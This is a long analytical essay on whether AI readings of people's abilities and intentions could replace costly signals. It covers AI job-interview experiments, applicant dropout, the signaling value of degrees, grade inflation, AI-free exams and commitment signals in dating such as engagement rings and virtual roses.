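In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of software job had all completed the interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the AI's report and recruiters who didn't. Both groups saw the résumé and an automated score for how well it matched the job. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had picked them. 46% of finalists passed when recruiters had seen the report, compared with 29% when they hadn't.

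The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior web-development job. The researchers invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview and sent the rest to ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group, and 19 from the AI-interview group passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the résumé group. This gap of 20 percentage points is weak evidence by itself, since randomly reshuffling the finalists produced one at least as large about 15% of the time. It becomes statistically significant after adjustment for the finalists' characteristics. But the recruiters with AI interviews also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from, and in one of Aka and colleagues' simulations, the larger pool alone accounted for 4.5 of the 20 percentage points.

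Part of the AI interview's value came from checking unverified claims on résumés. About 21% of those who completed it in the second experiment had listed a required skill on their résumé and then got the lowest possible rating for it. An outside developer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's classifications. This confirms that the applicants did not show the skill in the interview, although a few may have had it and performed badly.

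The AI interviews were most informative about junior candidates, who lose the most when written applications become uninformative. Aka and colleagues tried to predict who would pass the final interview, using records of 4,372 past candidates. They measured accuracy by how often a model ranked a candidate who passed above one who failed, which random guessing would do half the time. Adding the AI interview raised accuracy from 62% to 79% for junior candidates and from 78% to 86% for others.

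All these results use a hiring manager's opinion as the test of quality. If the AI and the manager both favor people who talk fluently about code, they will agree even when neither can tell who writes it well. Aka and colleagues had no data on how the hires performed at work.

The recruiters relied less on résumés when they had better information. In the first experiment, finalists chosen with the AI report had résumé scores 5.6 points lower on average. But the résumé score counts matching keywords, which applicants can add without effort, so recruiters were partly replacing an easy claim with a test. Experience is harder to acquire, and it lost some weight too. When the researchers ranked applicants by AI score instead of résumé score, the third who rose most averaged 2.7 years of experience, while the third who fell most averaged 5.6 years.

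### When AI scores the answers

Avery and colleagues tested how a commercial AI tool scores job applicants on qualities closer to character, such as drive, composure and dependability. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and asked applicants to record answers to five standard questions, including one about a time they felt overwhelmed. The tool scored transcripts of 1,019 interviews, and four professional recruiters scored the same interviews from the recordings.

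A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn, where about 44% of those they found had a new job or role. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of having one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores and 5.4 for an automated résumé score. The recruiters' scores added almost no information beyond the AI score.

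The AI score predicted who got a new job better than the recruiters did, but the recruiters predicted this poorly. The score explained about 2% of the variation in who got a new job (a correlation of 0.14). The figure would be a little higher if the outcome were not a simple yes or no. Getting a new job shows only that some employer liked the applicant. Most Fortune 100 companies use this scoring tool, so the score may predict hiring partly because other employers use similar scores to decide whom to hire.

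The recruiters' weakness was again inconsistency. Their scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. The later scores barely improved their predictions, so they seem to have formed an impression early and kept it. Their scores also drifted and became less predictive over the day. Only four recruiters took part, so others might do better or worse.

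The recruiters and the AI would also have advanced different applicants. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. These differences don't show which list was fairer, because nobody knows how good the applicants were.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 works on recruitment systems and found none establishing that an AI system can safely make the final employment decision.

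### Who drops out

An AI interview, however accurate, can't help applicants who don't complete it. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, 75% of those invited never did. Recruiters could still have picked these applicants from their résumés, but in practice didn't.

Avery and colleagues measured how much of this loss the interview itself causes. They asked one randomly chosen group only to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Of those asked for a recorded interview, 40% completed it. Of those invited to a live video interview with a person, 68% stayed in the process, although only 94 people received that invitation. The table shows the effect on applicants who looked strong by various measures.

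| Applicants | Continued when asked only to confirm interest | Completed a recorded interview | Share of continuing applicants lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 40% | 53% |
| College degree or higher | 87% | 41% | 53% |
| Top 10% by experience | 89% | 36% | 59% |
| Top 10% by résumé score | 92% | 44% | 52% |

Strong applicants dropped out about as often as everyone else, so the firm would lose half its best candidates without the average quality of its pool changing much. A slightly better assessment can make up for this loss. Suppose a firm hires the top scorer out of 100 applicants, using scores that correlate 0.3 with ability. On average, that person's ability is 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. If half the applicants leave at random, the firm needs a correlation of 0.34 to do equally well.

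Avery and colleagues told applicants whether AI or a person would score their recordings. AI scoring lowered completion by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Recording video instead of audio lowered it by 6, so AI was not the main reason people left. AI may matter more at other stages of hiring. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes an experiment with 4,562 job seekers in which participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI was matching people to jobs.

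A separate survey by Avery and colleagues helps explain the dislike of recorded interviews. They showed 606 people with relevant skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. People thought the recorded interview was less fair and guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants to it, compared with 21% for the live one. A live interview takes up an employer's time, so an invitation signals to applicants that the employer is seriously interested. When interviews take almost none of an employer's time, applicants learn much less about their chances from an invitation.

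The applicant pool would get worse if the people with the best alternatives left first, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's used-car market. People who already have jobs seem the most likely to leave, because they have less spare time and less to gain from a new job. This worry has appeared in the trade press, for example in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026).

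Suppose half of the 100 applicants have jobs and are on average half a standard deviation more able than the rest. If 80% of the employed applicants and 20% of the others leave, the pool again shrinks to 50, but its average ability also falls by 0.15 standard deviations. The firm then needs scores with a correlation of about 0.4, instead of 0.34, to hire someone as good as before.

The experiments provide only limited support for this explanation. In Avery and colleagues' survey, people who expected more interviews or higher pay elsewhere were no less willing to do a recorded interview. Aka and colleagues found that each additional year of experience raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, so ten years would add only 3 to 4 points. The applicant characteristics they could observe explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so differences they couldn't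 observe, including other job offers, could still have played a large role.

Surveys of what candidates intend to do suggest less resistance to AI interviews than their actual behavior does. Careerminds, a career-services company, asked 1,000 full-time workers in Britain what they would do if the first interview was with AI. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026), 11% said they would withdraw and a further 25% said it would depend on the role or salary. In another survey, reported by Fortune (2026), 38% of candidates said they had already withdrawn from a hiring process over an AI interview. These figures count people who object to AI, but many others may drop out only because they never find half an hour for the interview.

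Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete Avery and colleagues' recorded interviews, though equally likely to confirm their interest when no interview was required. An employer could therefore lose women at the interview stage even if the AI scores the women who complete it more favorably than recruiters would.

### The interview as a new costly signal

About 6,400 people completed the AI interview in Aka and colleagues' second experiment. Each interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so together they spent between 3,200 and 4,300 hours competing for 35 places in the final interview. Before ChatGPT, the average applicant on Freelancer.com spent less than a minute and a half applying. AI made the interview cheap for the employer, who then had little reason to limit how many applicants took it, even though it used up the applicants' time.

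Employers may learn something from whether an applicant completes the AI interview at all. Aka and colleagues checked some applicants' LinkedIn profiles five months later and found that 21% of those who had failed the interview had a new job, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. They interpret completion as a sign of motivation to find work. It seems to be a weak sign of ability, because applicants whom a statistical model predicted would do well were no more likely to finish after controlling for other characteristics. Applicants may therefore complete the interview because they want a job more, whereas able people in Spence's model signal because their signaling costs are lower.

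Employers also seem to be adding AI interviews without dropping their other checks. In the Greenhouse poll, 57% of recruiters said they had added another human interview in response to the surge in AI-driven applications. A firm might eventually drop some of these checks if it learned that the AI interview predicts performance well enough, but it would need to follow its hires for years to find out. The available outcomes are much shorter-term or less direct: productivity and a month's retention in customer service, a hiring manager's approval in software, and a new job title on LinkedIn.

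These experiments also can't show whether people will spend less on credentials, because the applicants had already chosen their education with many employers in mind. If a single firm starts using AI interviews, a student's reasons for getting a degree hardly change. A better test would compare occupations where most employers adopted AI interviews early with those where most adopted them late, to see whether early adoption led fewer people to enroll in the relevant courses. Even that comparison could mislead, because students may also avoid an occupation if they expect AI to take over the work.

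## Degrees and other credentials

A student has several reasons to get a degree, and direct reading would remove only some of them.

| What a degree provides | Could direct reading replace it? |
|---|---|
| Skills, such as how to design a bridge | No. A reading can detect a skill but can't teach it |
| Evidence of ability | Yes, if the reading is accurate and employers believe it |
| Evidence of persistence and willingness to follow rules | Perhaps, but probably only with a long record of behavior |
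| Contact with classmates, teachers and employers who recruit on campus | Mostly no, though employers could use readings to find people they would otherwise miss |
| Permission to work in a regulated profession, such as medicine | Not unless the regulator accepts the reading |

A medical student would stay enrolled even if an AI system could read their ability perfectly. A philosophy student who plans to apply for general office jobs might leave, because employers have little use for the subject and mostly use the degree to judge what sort of person the applicant is. The number of students who would leave depends on how much of a degree's value comes from signaling.

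### Signaling or skills?

Caplan thinks most of education's effect on earnings and employment comes from signaling. In *The Case against Education*, he compares a sculptor, who makes a stone more valuable by shaping it, with an appraiser, who makes it more valuable by judging it. A review from the Cato Institute quotes his "reasonable estimate of 80%" for signaling's share of the effect.

Much of Caplan's case rests on the *sheepskin effect*, the jump in pay that comes with finishing a degree. If employers paid for what students learn, pay would rise fairly evenly with each year of study. According to the passage of the book quoted in Isegoria's *Over 60% of the education premium turns out to be a sheepskin* (2026), graduation accounts for more than 60% of the extra pay. In his lecture notes, *The Signs of Signaling*, Caplan asks students to imagine missing their last final exam and ending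 up one class short of a degree. One class teaches little, so anyone who would go back to finish it presumably wants the diploma. In Bet On It's *A Brief Letter on Signaling*, he adds that students learn a modest amount on average, and often nothing, yet employers pay graduates a large premium.

The sheepskin effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who drop out differ from people who finish. Some dropouts were struggling, ill or bored, and employers may notice this without looking at the diploma. Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, give this as a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from the effect. McPherson, in a review that shares the title of Caplan's book, *The Case against Education*, also objects that Caplan tends to define skills narrowly.

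A fairer test compares people who differ only in whether they have the diploma. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compared workers who had barely passed a high school exit exam with workers who had barely failed it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so any difference in pay should come from the diploma itself. An earlier report under the same title, on Florida and Texas (Martorell and Clark, 2010), found that the diploma had little effect on earnings and could rule out a signaling value of more than 5% or 6%. But a borderline student's high school diploma is very different from a university degree. Employers could also have seen that both groups stayed in school, which is already some evidence of persistence.

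Changes in compulsory schooling offer another way to separate signaling from skills. Between 1960 and 1975, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change at different times. If an employer knows that a worker stayed in school only because the law required it, the employer can't infer anything about the worker's ability from the extra years and should pay only for what the worker learned. An employer who doesn't know about the law would also pay for the ability that longer schooling usually indicates.

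Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, assumed that employers knew when the law had changed in the main town of each local labor market, but not in the small municipalities around it. For men from the small municipalities, the return to an extra year of school started high and fell to about 5.5% after 15 years of work. For men from the main towns, it averaged 8.8% and did not change systematically over their careers. From these two patterns, the researchers estimated a lifetime return of 7.9% per year of school, 70% of it from higher productivity and 30% from signaling. This split depends on their assumption about what employers knew, and it applies to the eighth and ninth years of school. The split for a fourth year of university might be very different.

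If direct reading removed the signaling part of a 7.9% return, the return would fall to about 5.5% with a 30% signaling share and to 1.6% with Caplan's 80%. A student who could earn 4% on other investments would stay in school at 5.5% but leave at 1.6%. The Norwegian and exit-exam studies isolate signaling better than the sheepskin effect does, so 80% seems too high for school. There is less reason to be confident that it is too high for university.

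Whether the benefit of sorting people into suitable jobs outweighs the cost of signaling depends partly on how common able people are. Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, analyzes a version of Spence's model in which less able people produce more in unskilled jobs than in skilled ones. Suppose, for example, that everyone produces 1 in an unskilled job, while in a skilled job able people produce 2 and others 0.5. Able people can prove their ability at a cost of 0.5. If 20% of workers are able and nobody signals, employers put everyone in unskilled jobs and average output is 1. Signaling raises the average, after its cost, to 1.1, and a free, perfect AI reading of ability raises it to 1.2. If 60% of workers are able and nobody signals, employers put everyone in skilled jobs and average output is 1.4. Able people would still signal, since they would net 1.5, but this would lower the average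 to 1.3 after the cost of signaling. An AI reading would raise it to 1.6.

### How fast employers find out

Employers also learn about ability by watching people work, which limits how long a misleading degree can raise someone's pay. To measure this learning, researchers need information about workers that employers lack. Henry Farber and Robert Gibbons used an American survey that includes scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures cognitive skill. Employers mostly don't see these scores. If employers learn about ability, pay should follow the scores more closely as workers gain experience.

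*Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) added a second prediction, that employers who use schooling as a rough guide to ability should rely on it less as they learn more about a worker. Both predictions held among young men in the survey. Ablay and Lange estimated the size of the change for people born between 1957 and 1964. Among new workers with the same schooling, test scores made almost no difference to pay. In the long run, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 16% more pay, while the premium for a year of schooling fell from about 11% to 5.5%.

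Lange (2007) found in *The Speed of Employer Learning* that employers' initial errors about workers halve within three years. In his model, if errors take *h* years to halve, the share left after *t* years is *h*/(*h* + *t*). If *h* is 3, a quarter of the error remains after nine years and a tenth after 27.

Suppose a low type passes for a high type at the start of a 40-year career and discounts future income at 5% a year. If employers never discovered the mistake, the low type would collect the full benefit every year. If employers' errors halve in three years, passing is worth about 29% as much. High types still signal in the two-type example, but the education needed to deter low types falls from 1 unit to 0.29, and the cost of that education to a high type falls from 0.5 to about 0.14.

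Using estimates like these, Lange calculated that signaling accounts for at most 3% to 26% of the return to schooling, depending on the discount rate. If employers learn at the slowest rate consistent with his data, the range is 6% to 47%. He had to assume that the cost of schooling is mostly delayed earnings. In *Education isn’t mainly about signalling* (Marginal Revolution, 2008), Tyler Cowen called this kind of evidence "devastating to the signaling hypothesis" and asked why anyone would need years of school to prove something an employer often discovers within months.

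That verdict now looks too strong. For Americans born between 1980 and 1984, Ablay and Lange estimate that employers' errors about workers' ability take about eight years to halve, or 15 years if they measure learning by the falling premium for schooling. If errors take eight years to halve, being taken for a high-ability worker is worth 47% of its full value instead of 29%. Ablay and Lange still conclude that signaling makes up at most about a quarter of the return to schooling, but they say the evidence is thin.

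Employers also learn only about people they hire. A firm that rejects everyone without a degree never finds out that some of them would have been good at the job. Even among graduates, a signal can have lasting effects if it decides where someone starts. Astruc--Le Souder, Bargain and Locks (2026), in *A Question of Honor?*, found that high honors raised graduates' monthly chance of finding a job by about 40%. The wage premium from honors disappeared within two years, which is consistent with employers learning quickly, but graduates with high honors also got better positions and moved to permanent contracts sooner, and those advantages lasted.

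Employers' learning about workers on the job is the nearest existing equivalent to direct reading. Under Lange's model, a reading with correlation *r* removes as much uncertainty as *h* × *r*²/(1 − *r*²) years of watching someone work, where *h* is the number of years of watching that halves the uncertainty.

| Correlation of reading with ability | Equivalent time on the job if errors halve in 3 years | If errors halve in 8 years |
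|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 1.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 13 years | 34 years |

The correlation in the table is with the part of productivity that employers can't already infer from schooling. AI personality readings typically correlate at 0.2 to 0.6 with questionnaire scores, which are much easier to predict, so these readings would be worth less than the table suggests. It would still be useful to know as much about every applicant before hiring as an employer learns in a few months of work, since a probation period provides that knowledge about only one person at a time.

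### Why aptitude tests haven't replaced degrees

Employers have had cheap aptitude tests for decades, and these take an afternoon, compared with four years for a degree. If a degree were mainly evidence of intelligence, tests should have replaced it long ago.

One explanation is the law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that employers can't use tests that disproportionately exclude minority applicants unless the tests relate to the job. The John Locke Foundation argues that this made general aptitude testing "a legal minefield" and that employers turned to college credentials instead. Slate Star Codex's *Don’t Blame Griggs* (2017) disputes the story. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2012), points out that degrees paid well before discrimination laws existed. He adds that, as far as he knows, applicants can safely volunteer test scores that employers can't safely request.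 The Court rejected the company's high school diploma requirement as well as its tests, so the ruling gave employers no clear reason to prefer credentials.

Legal risk may still have discouraged some employers from testing. An AI reading used to choose among applicants is also a selection method, so it could face the same legal challenge if it excludes one group more often than another. A blogger quoted in Bet On It's *IQ and Hiring* says instead that employers don't use such tests because they don't believe in them. Employers might not believe in AI readings either.

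A better explanation may be that employers also want persistence. Someone who can concentrate for two hours may not be able to finish four years of dull work. In Caplan's account, graduating shows that a person takes social norms seriously and has the intelligence and work ethic to follow them. If a test measures only intelligence, the employer has to guess about the other traits, and will guess unfavorably about a capable person who skipped college.

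Suppose 80% of people with high test scores are persistent, and 90% of the persistent ones finish college but only 20% of the others do. A high scorer without a degree then has only a one-in-three chance of being persistent, compared with 95% for a high scorer with one. An applicant without a degree may have skipped college because it was a waste of money, but most high scorers without degrees lack persistence.

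An AI reading of persistence could help, but it would have to be very accurate. If it classified 80% of people correctly, a favorable reading would raise the chance that the applicant is persistent from 33% to 67%, still far below the graduate's 95%. Matching the graduate would take about 97% accuracy. The applicant would also do better if more people like them skipped college. If half of the persistent high scorers skipped it, the chance would be 71% even without a reading. But nobody wants to be among the first to skip college, which is the same coordination problem as in Kurlat and Scheuer's model.

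An employer can drop a degree requirement from its job advertisements and still hire mostly graduates, so researchers would need to look at who gets hired to find out whether degrees matter less.

### What managers do with coarse grades

Degrees and grades can also become less informative without AI. Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, gave a math test to 200 students and recent graduates, then asked 926 people acting as hiring managers to set wages for some of them. The managers saw each candidate's gender and letter grade. Managers earned more when the wage matched the candidate's score on the math section of the SAT, a college admission test, which the researchers used as a proxy for ability. The researchers randomly varied whether managers saw nine possible grades or only three, and whether the three were Bs or As.

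| | Nine grades, C− to A+ | Three grades, B− to B+ | Three grades, A− to A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the grade when setting wages | 92% | 57% | 73% |
| Change in offers to the top third, in SAT points | – | −39 | −18 |
| Change in offers to the bottom third, in SAT points | – | +51 | +63 |
| Effect on the gender wage gap of each point by which a manager expects men to outscore women | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

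With fewer grades, managers relied more on what they already believed, and their wage offers became about 7% less accurate. They paid more to whichever gender they expected to be better at math. They also favored inflated As over equally informative Bs, even though they knew how the grading worked.

A more precise measure could therefore make employers rely less on stereotypes, and an AI reading might provide one. But the managers also trusted the grades far too much. They knew that the test correlated only 0.54 with SAT scores. The researchers calculated that they should therefore have put about 25% of the weight on the grade, but with nine grades, they put 92% on it. They behaved as if they had forgotten that a test score is an imperfect measure of ability. If employers treat an AI score in the same way, they could give a reading with a correlation of 0.5 far too much weight.

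These managers were members of the public recruited online, and only about half had any hiring experience. Professionals who see how their hires turn out might learn to be more cautious.

### Exams without AI

When students can use AI for coursework, a good record no longer shows whether they learned anything. One solution is to test them without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site where people can practice with AI. Some of them also competed in two international contests that ban AI and hold their finals under in-person supervision.

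Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, so he looked for signs of it in practice sessions, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Among users who had not reached the supervised contests, those with signs one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among users who had reached those contests. Among university finalists who started in the AI era, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

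Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to help them practice while others have it solve the practice problems for them, and that only the first group gets through supervised qualifying rounds. The evidence is indirect, because solving a problem at the first attempt can also be a sign of skill, and the timing of the change in practice did not closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. But experiments support the distinction. In a trial of high school math students that Yao cites, access to ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers raised practice grades without that loss.

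Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, show how good such a test has to be. Young researchers in their model can study a field deeply or use AI to produce papers without understanding it. Recruiters see the papers and the result of an interview. Everyone who understands the field passes the interview, and some of those who don't understand it fail. Suppose a job is worth $100,000 to an applicant and deep study costs $30,000 more than using AI. If recruiters hire everyone who has many papers and passes the interview, able applicants study deeply only if the interview fails at least 30% of those who used AI instead.

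The model also has worse outcomes. If papers alone are valuable enough to justify hiring someone, everyone who can take the shortcut does, and the interview makes no difference. If recruiters care about understanding but expect nobody to have it, they hire no one, and applicants have no reason to study. In the model, a better but still imperfect test doesn't rule out this second outcome, because recruiters can always attribute a pass to luck.

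### Learning without an earned record

An AI reading could replace supervised exams, but its effect on learning would depend on what it measured. If employers hired 18-year-olds based on a reading of aptitude, which studying couldn't change, students would lose one reason to study.

Students would still have some reason to learn useful skills, since employers would eventually see the quality of their work. By the same arithmetic as before, a student who learned something useful that employers couldn't see at first would receive about 71% of its lifetime value if employers' errors halve in three years, and 53% if they halve in eight. Ablay and Lange argue more generally that people invest too little in skills employers can't observe directly, and that the shortfall depends on how fast employers learn. An aptitude reading would most weaken the incentive to learn in jobs where employers take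 years to recognize good work.

If the AI instead measures what a person can do now, learning raises the score, and the student gets the full benefit of that learning from their first job onwards. The score also doesn't depend on where they learned. Someone who taught themselves accounting from free material would get the same score as a graduate who knew as much, so universities would have to compete on how well they teach.

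Some evidence suggests that students learn less when their record depends less on what they know. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) found in *Easy A's, Less Pay* that students assigned to teachers who inflate average grades later get lower test scores, are less likely to finish high school or enroll in college, and earn less. A teacher whose inflation is one standard deviation higher reduces the combined lifetime earnings of each year's students by $213,872 in present value. But inflation that only turns failing grades into passing ones increased high school graduation and had limited long-run effects. These students were still in school, whereas someone who left because an AI reading had already got them a job would lose the teaching but gain years of work experience.

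Replacing degrees with AI readings is harder for persistence, because people may acquire it partly by getting through school. Cowen argues that education mainly trains people in more productive habits. If he is right, a reading of persistence at 18 would measure habits that are still forming, and students hired early because of that reading might never finish forming them. Similarly, Yao's results don't settle whether supervised contests only select people who already practice seriously or whether people practice seriously because they know a contest is coming. If contests only select, an accurate reading could replace them with little loss. Otherwise, the reading would also have to give people a reason to prepare.

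## Traits and commitments in dating and trust

Employers mostly want to know what an applicant is like, since almost any firm can use a conscientious worker. People choosing a partner also want to know what that person will do for them in particular. A man can be kind, patient and honest and still not want to marry the woman he is seeing, and she couldn't learn that from even a perfect reading of his character.

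A *commitment signal* is a costly act that shows or creates an intention towards a particular person or group. AI might make the act unnecessary if it only shows an intention, but the AI would have to read how someone feels about one person, not just their general traits. If the act creates the intention or makes it last, AI can't replace it by reading people, because predicting that someone will leave doesn't make them stay.

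### Rings, courtships, gifts and initiations

Most costly acts between people do several jobs at once, and a perfect reading of character would take over only some of them.

| Costly act | What a perfect reading of character could replace | What the act could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ring | Proof of wealth or generosity | Give the buyer something to lose by leaving |
| Long courtship | Time spent finding out what the other person is like | Build a shared life, and use up time the person could have spent on others |
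| Gift | Proof of generosity | Show that the giver paid attention to this recipient |
| Painful initiation | Proof of toughness | Make leaving harder, or make members value the group more |

If the only function of an expensive ring is to put off insincere suitors, as Caplan argues, an AI system that read intentions perfectly could identify them without one. But intentions change, and a ring may affect how. Suppose a man sincerely means to marry, but will later meet someone else. Leaving for her could be worth anything from $10,000 less to $10,000 more to him than staying, with every value equally likely. He then leaves half the time. If leaving also costs him a $5,000 ring, he leaves only a quarter of the time. Even if an AI system could predict the 50% chance exactly, his fiancée would still be better off with the ring, because it halves that chance.

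The ring deters him from leaving only if he loses the $5,000 by leaving and keeps it by staying. If he can demand the ring back, he loses nothing by leaving. If he regards the money as gone either way, it is a sunk cost and doesn't affect his decision. A ring that a married couple would own together falls somewhere in between, so it probably deters him less than its price suggests.

A reader of Caplan's Econlib post cited David Friedman's explanation for expensive engagement rings. American courts stopped awarding damages for breach of promise to marry in the 1930s, and a woman whose fiancé left could at least sell the ring. On this account, the ring replaced a legal penalty and had little to do with proving anyone's character. The timing alone is weak evidence, because a lot else changed in those years.

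Besides revealing traits, a long courtship gives couples time to build a shared history. In *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, a review of research on romantic feelings, Eastwick and Joel (2025) argue that couples partly create their compatibility by building up habits, memories and private meanings together. Most relationships grow out of a friendship or acquaintance, often over weeks or months. An AI reading of someone's character might prevent a few disappointing first dates, but it can't supply that history.

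Courtship may not test character very carefully. In one experiment that Eastwick and Joel describe, participants chose a favorite dating profile and then learned that the person had at least two traits they had called dealbreakers. When the researchers added that this person was in the laboratory and had chosen them back, 74% agreed to a date. Couples also often move in together within six months, without much deliberation. If people ignore what they already know about a partner, better information would change little.

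An AI that knew the recipient's tastes might choose a better gift than the giver would, but the gift would then be weaker evidence that the giver had been paying attention. Reading the giver's character would not restore that evidence, since a generous person may be generous to everyone without paying particular attention to the recipient. Givers might turn to things AI can't produce for them, such as an afternoon of their time.

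Some initiations close off alternatives. A gang tattoo makes rival gangs and many employers less likely to accept the member, so it keeps people in the group even if they were lukewarm when they joined. An ordeal that leaves no mark can create loyalty only by changing how people feel, and there is some evidence that it does. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had women read embarrassing material aloud before joining a discussion group. Those who read the most embarrassing version rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than the others did, though such ratings are weak evidence of loyalty under pressure. If an ordeal only screens out timid people, AI that could read timidity accurately enough would make it unnecessary.

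### Virtual roses

Dating sites sold signals of intent long before they had chatbots. Slate (2012) reported that Plentyoffish sold "Serious Member" badges, while Cupid.com let members attach a rose icon to a limited number of messages. A badge shows everyone the same thing about a member, while a rose shows its recipient that the sender picked them over other people.

Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, tested roses at two online dating events in South Korea with 613 participants. Each person could send up to ten standard proposals over five days and then accept up to ten. Most participants had two free roses to attach to their proposals, but a randomly chosen fifth had eight. Recipients didn't know that some senders had more.

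Someone who sent a rose gave up only the chance to send it to someone else, but that was enough to make it informative. Suppose everyone sends ten proposals but is strongly interested in only two of the recipients. If they have two roses and use them sincerely, every rose marks strong interest. If they send eight roses, at most a quarter do, and if they send ten, a rose adds no information to the proposal.

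Participants accepted about 15% of proposals. Before any adjustment, men accepted 23.6% of proposals with a rose and 19.7% without, and women accepted 12.9% and 12.3%. Lee and Niederle then compared proposals to the same recipient and adjusted for the sender's age, location, desirability and how much of their profile the company had verified. They found that a rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Being in the middle desirability group instead of the bottom one raised it by about 5 points, and being in the top group by about 18.

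Senders might have saved their roses for people who were likely to accept anyway. The random allocation of roses helps test for this, because people given eight roses attached them more often for reasons unrelated to the recipient. The estimate based on this allocation was similar, at 4.1 points, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. The evidence is stronger when the sender was more desirable than the recipient. In those cases, a rose raised the acceptance rate by more than half.

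Those recipients had the most reason to doubt that the sender was serious. The most desirable recipients did not respond to roses at all, presumably because they took interest for granted, yet they received about 30% of them. Many participants also left roses unused, including 69% of the women. (A rose makes interest harder to deny, which may have put some people off.)

The company already had something like a direct reading of its members, because it gave each one a hidden desirability score from 0 to 100 based on earnings, assets, job security, height, weight, photograph, college, subject of study and family background. If AI let everyone see such scores, roses might well become more useful. Someone who learned that an admirer ranked far above them would want to know whether the admirer was serious, which the score doesn't measure. AI-written affectionate messages wouldn't make roses less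 useful, as long as the platform limits how many roses each person can send.

### Can traits predict attraction?

People could skip most first dates if a dating service could predict from their traits whether they would like each other. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested this in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* with 350 students at speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007. The students filled in questionnaires covering more than 100 traits and preferences, including personality, values, attractiveness and what they wanted in a partner. One to two weeks later, each had four-minute dates with about 12 people and rated their desire for each one on a nine-point scale.

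The researchers split every rating into parts. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5, Ann's average rating of her dates is 6, and the average rating that Ben receives is also 6. Ann is one point keener than average and Ben is one point more popular, so we would expect her to give him a 7. If she gives him a 9, the extra 2 points are her particular desire for Ben. A matching service that claims to find the right person for each user has to predict this particular desire.

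| Part of desire | Share of all variation | How much of it the questionnaires predicted |
|---|---|---|
| How keen someone is on their dates in general | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How much their dates desire them in general | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| Particular desire for one person | 31–36% | Essentially none |
| Measurement error | 27–32% | – |

The prediction method was a *random forest*, which averages thousands of decision trees and can detect combinations of traits that nobody specified in advance. It predicted who would be popular and who would be picky, but its predictions of one person's particular desire for another were usually slightly less accurate than guessing the average every time.

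The same method predicted 16–29% of particular desire from what people reported just after the date, so it could find a pattern. But the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry with the date. Asking about chemistry is close to asking about desire again, so the result explains attraction poorly.

Joel and colleagues consider two interpretations. The first is that researchers measured the wrong traits, or that particular desire depends on thousands of tiny combinations of traits that only a much larger sample would reveal. The second is that it arises from the meeting itself, in which case no reading of the two people beforehand would predict it. The students they studied were also similar in age and education. In a more varied group, a service could predict a good deal from age alone, because 20-year-olds mostly prefer to date other 20-year-olds.

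Later work found slightly more evidence that people's stated preferences predict how they feel about a partner. Eastwick and Joel describe a study of more than 10,000 people in 43 countries that compared the partner people said they wanted with the one they had or hoped for. After the researchers removed the effect of traits that nearly everyone likes, a closer match across 35 traits was associated with more positive feelings, but the correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for under 4% of the variation. Some participants were also already in couples and may have adjusted their ideals to fit their partner.

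Traits also seem to lose importance as people get to know each other. In Eastwick and Joel's review, a person's stable traits account for 20–25% of the variation in how others feel about them at first, but only 5–6% once they know each other well. The correlation between physical attractiveness, as rated by outsiders, and romantic feelings falls from 0.37 at first meetings to 0.08 in established relationships. It may fall before a relationship begins. *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2023) followed single people through that stage, and the review puts the correlation there at 0.03.

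An AI that could read traits almost perfectly would therefore be most useful to someone deciding whom to meet. It could reveal who is cruel, who is widely liked and who wants children, but on this evidence it would reveal much less about which two people will be happy together.

### Sending an AI clone

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) notes that some dating platforms have begun to look for compatible pairs by simulating conversations between AI imitations of their users, rather than by comparing traits. These clones can meet thousands of people, but they only approximate their users.

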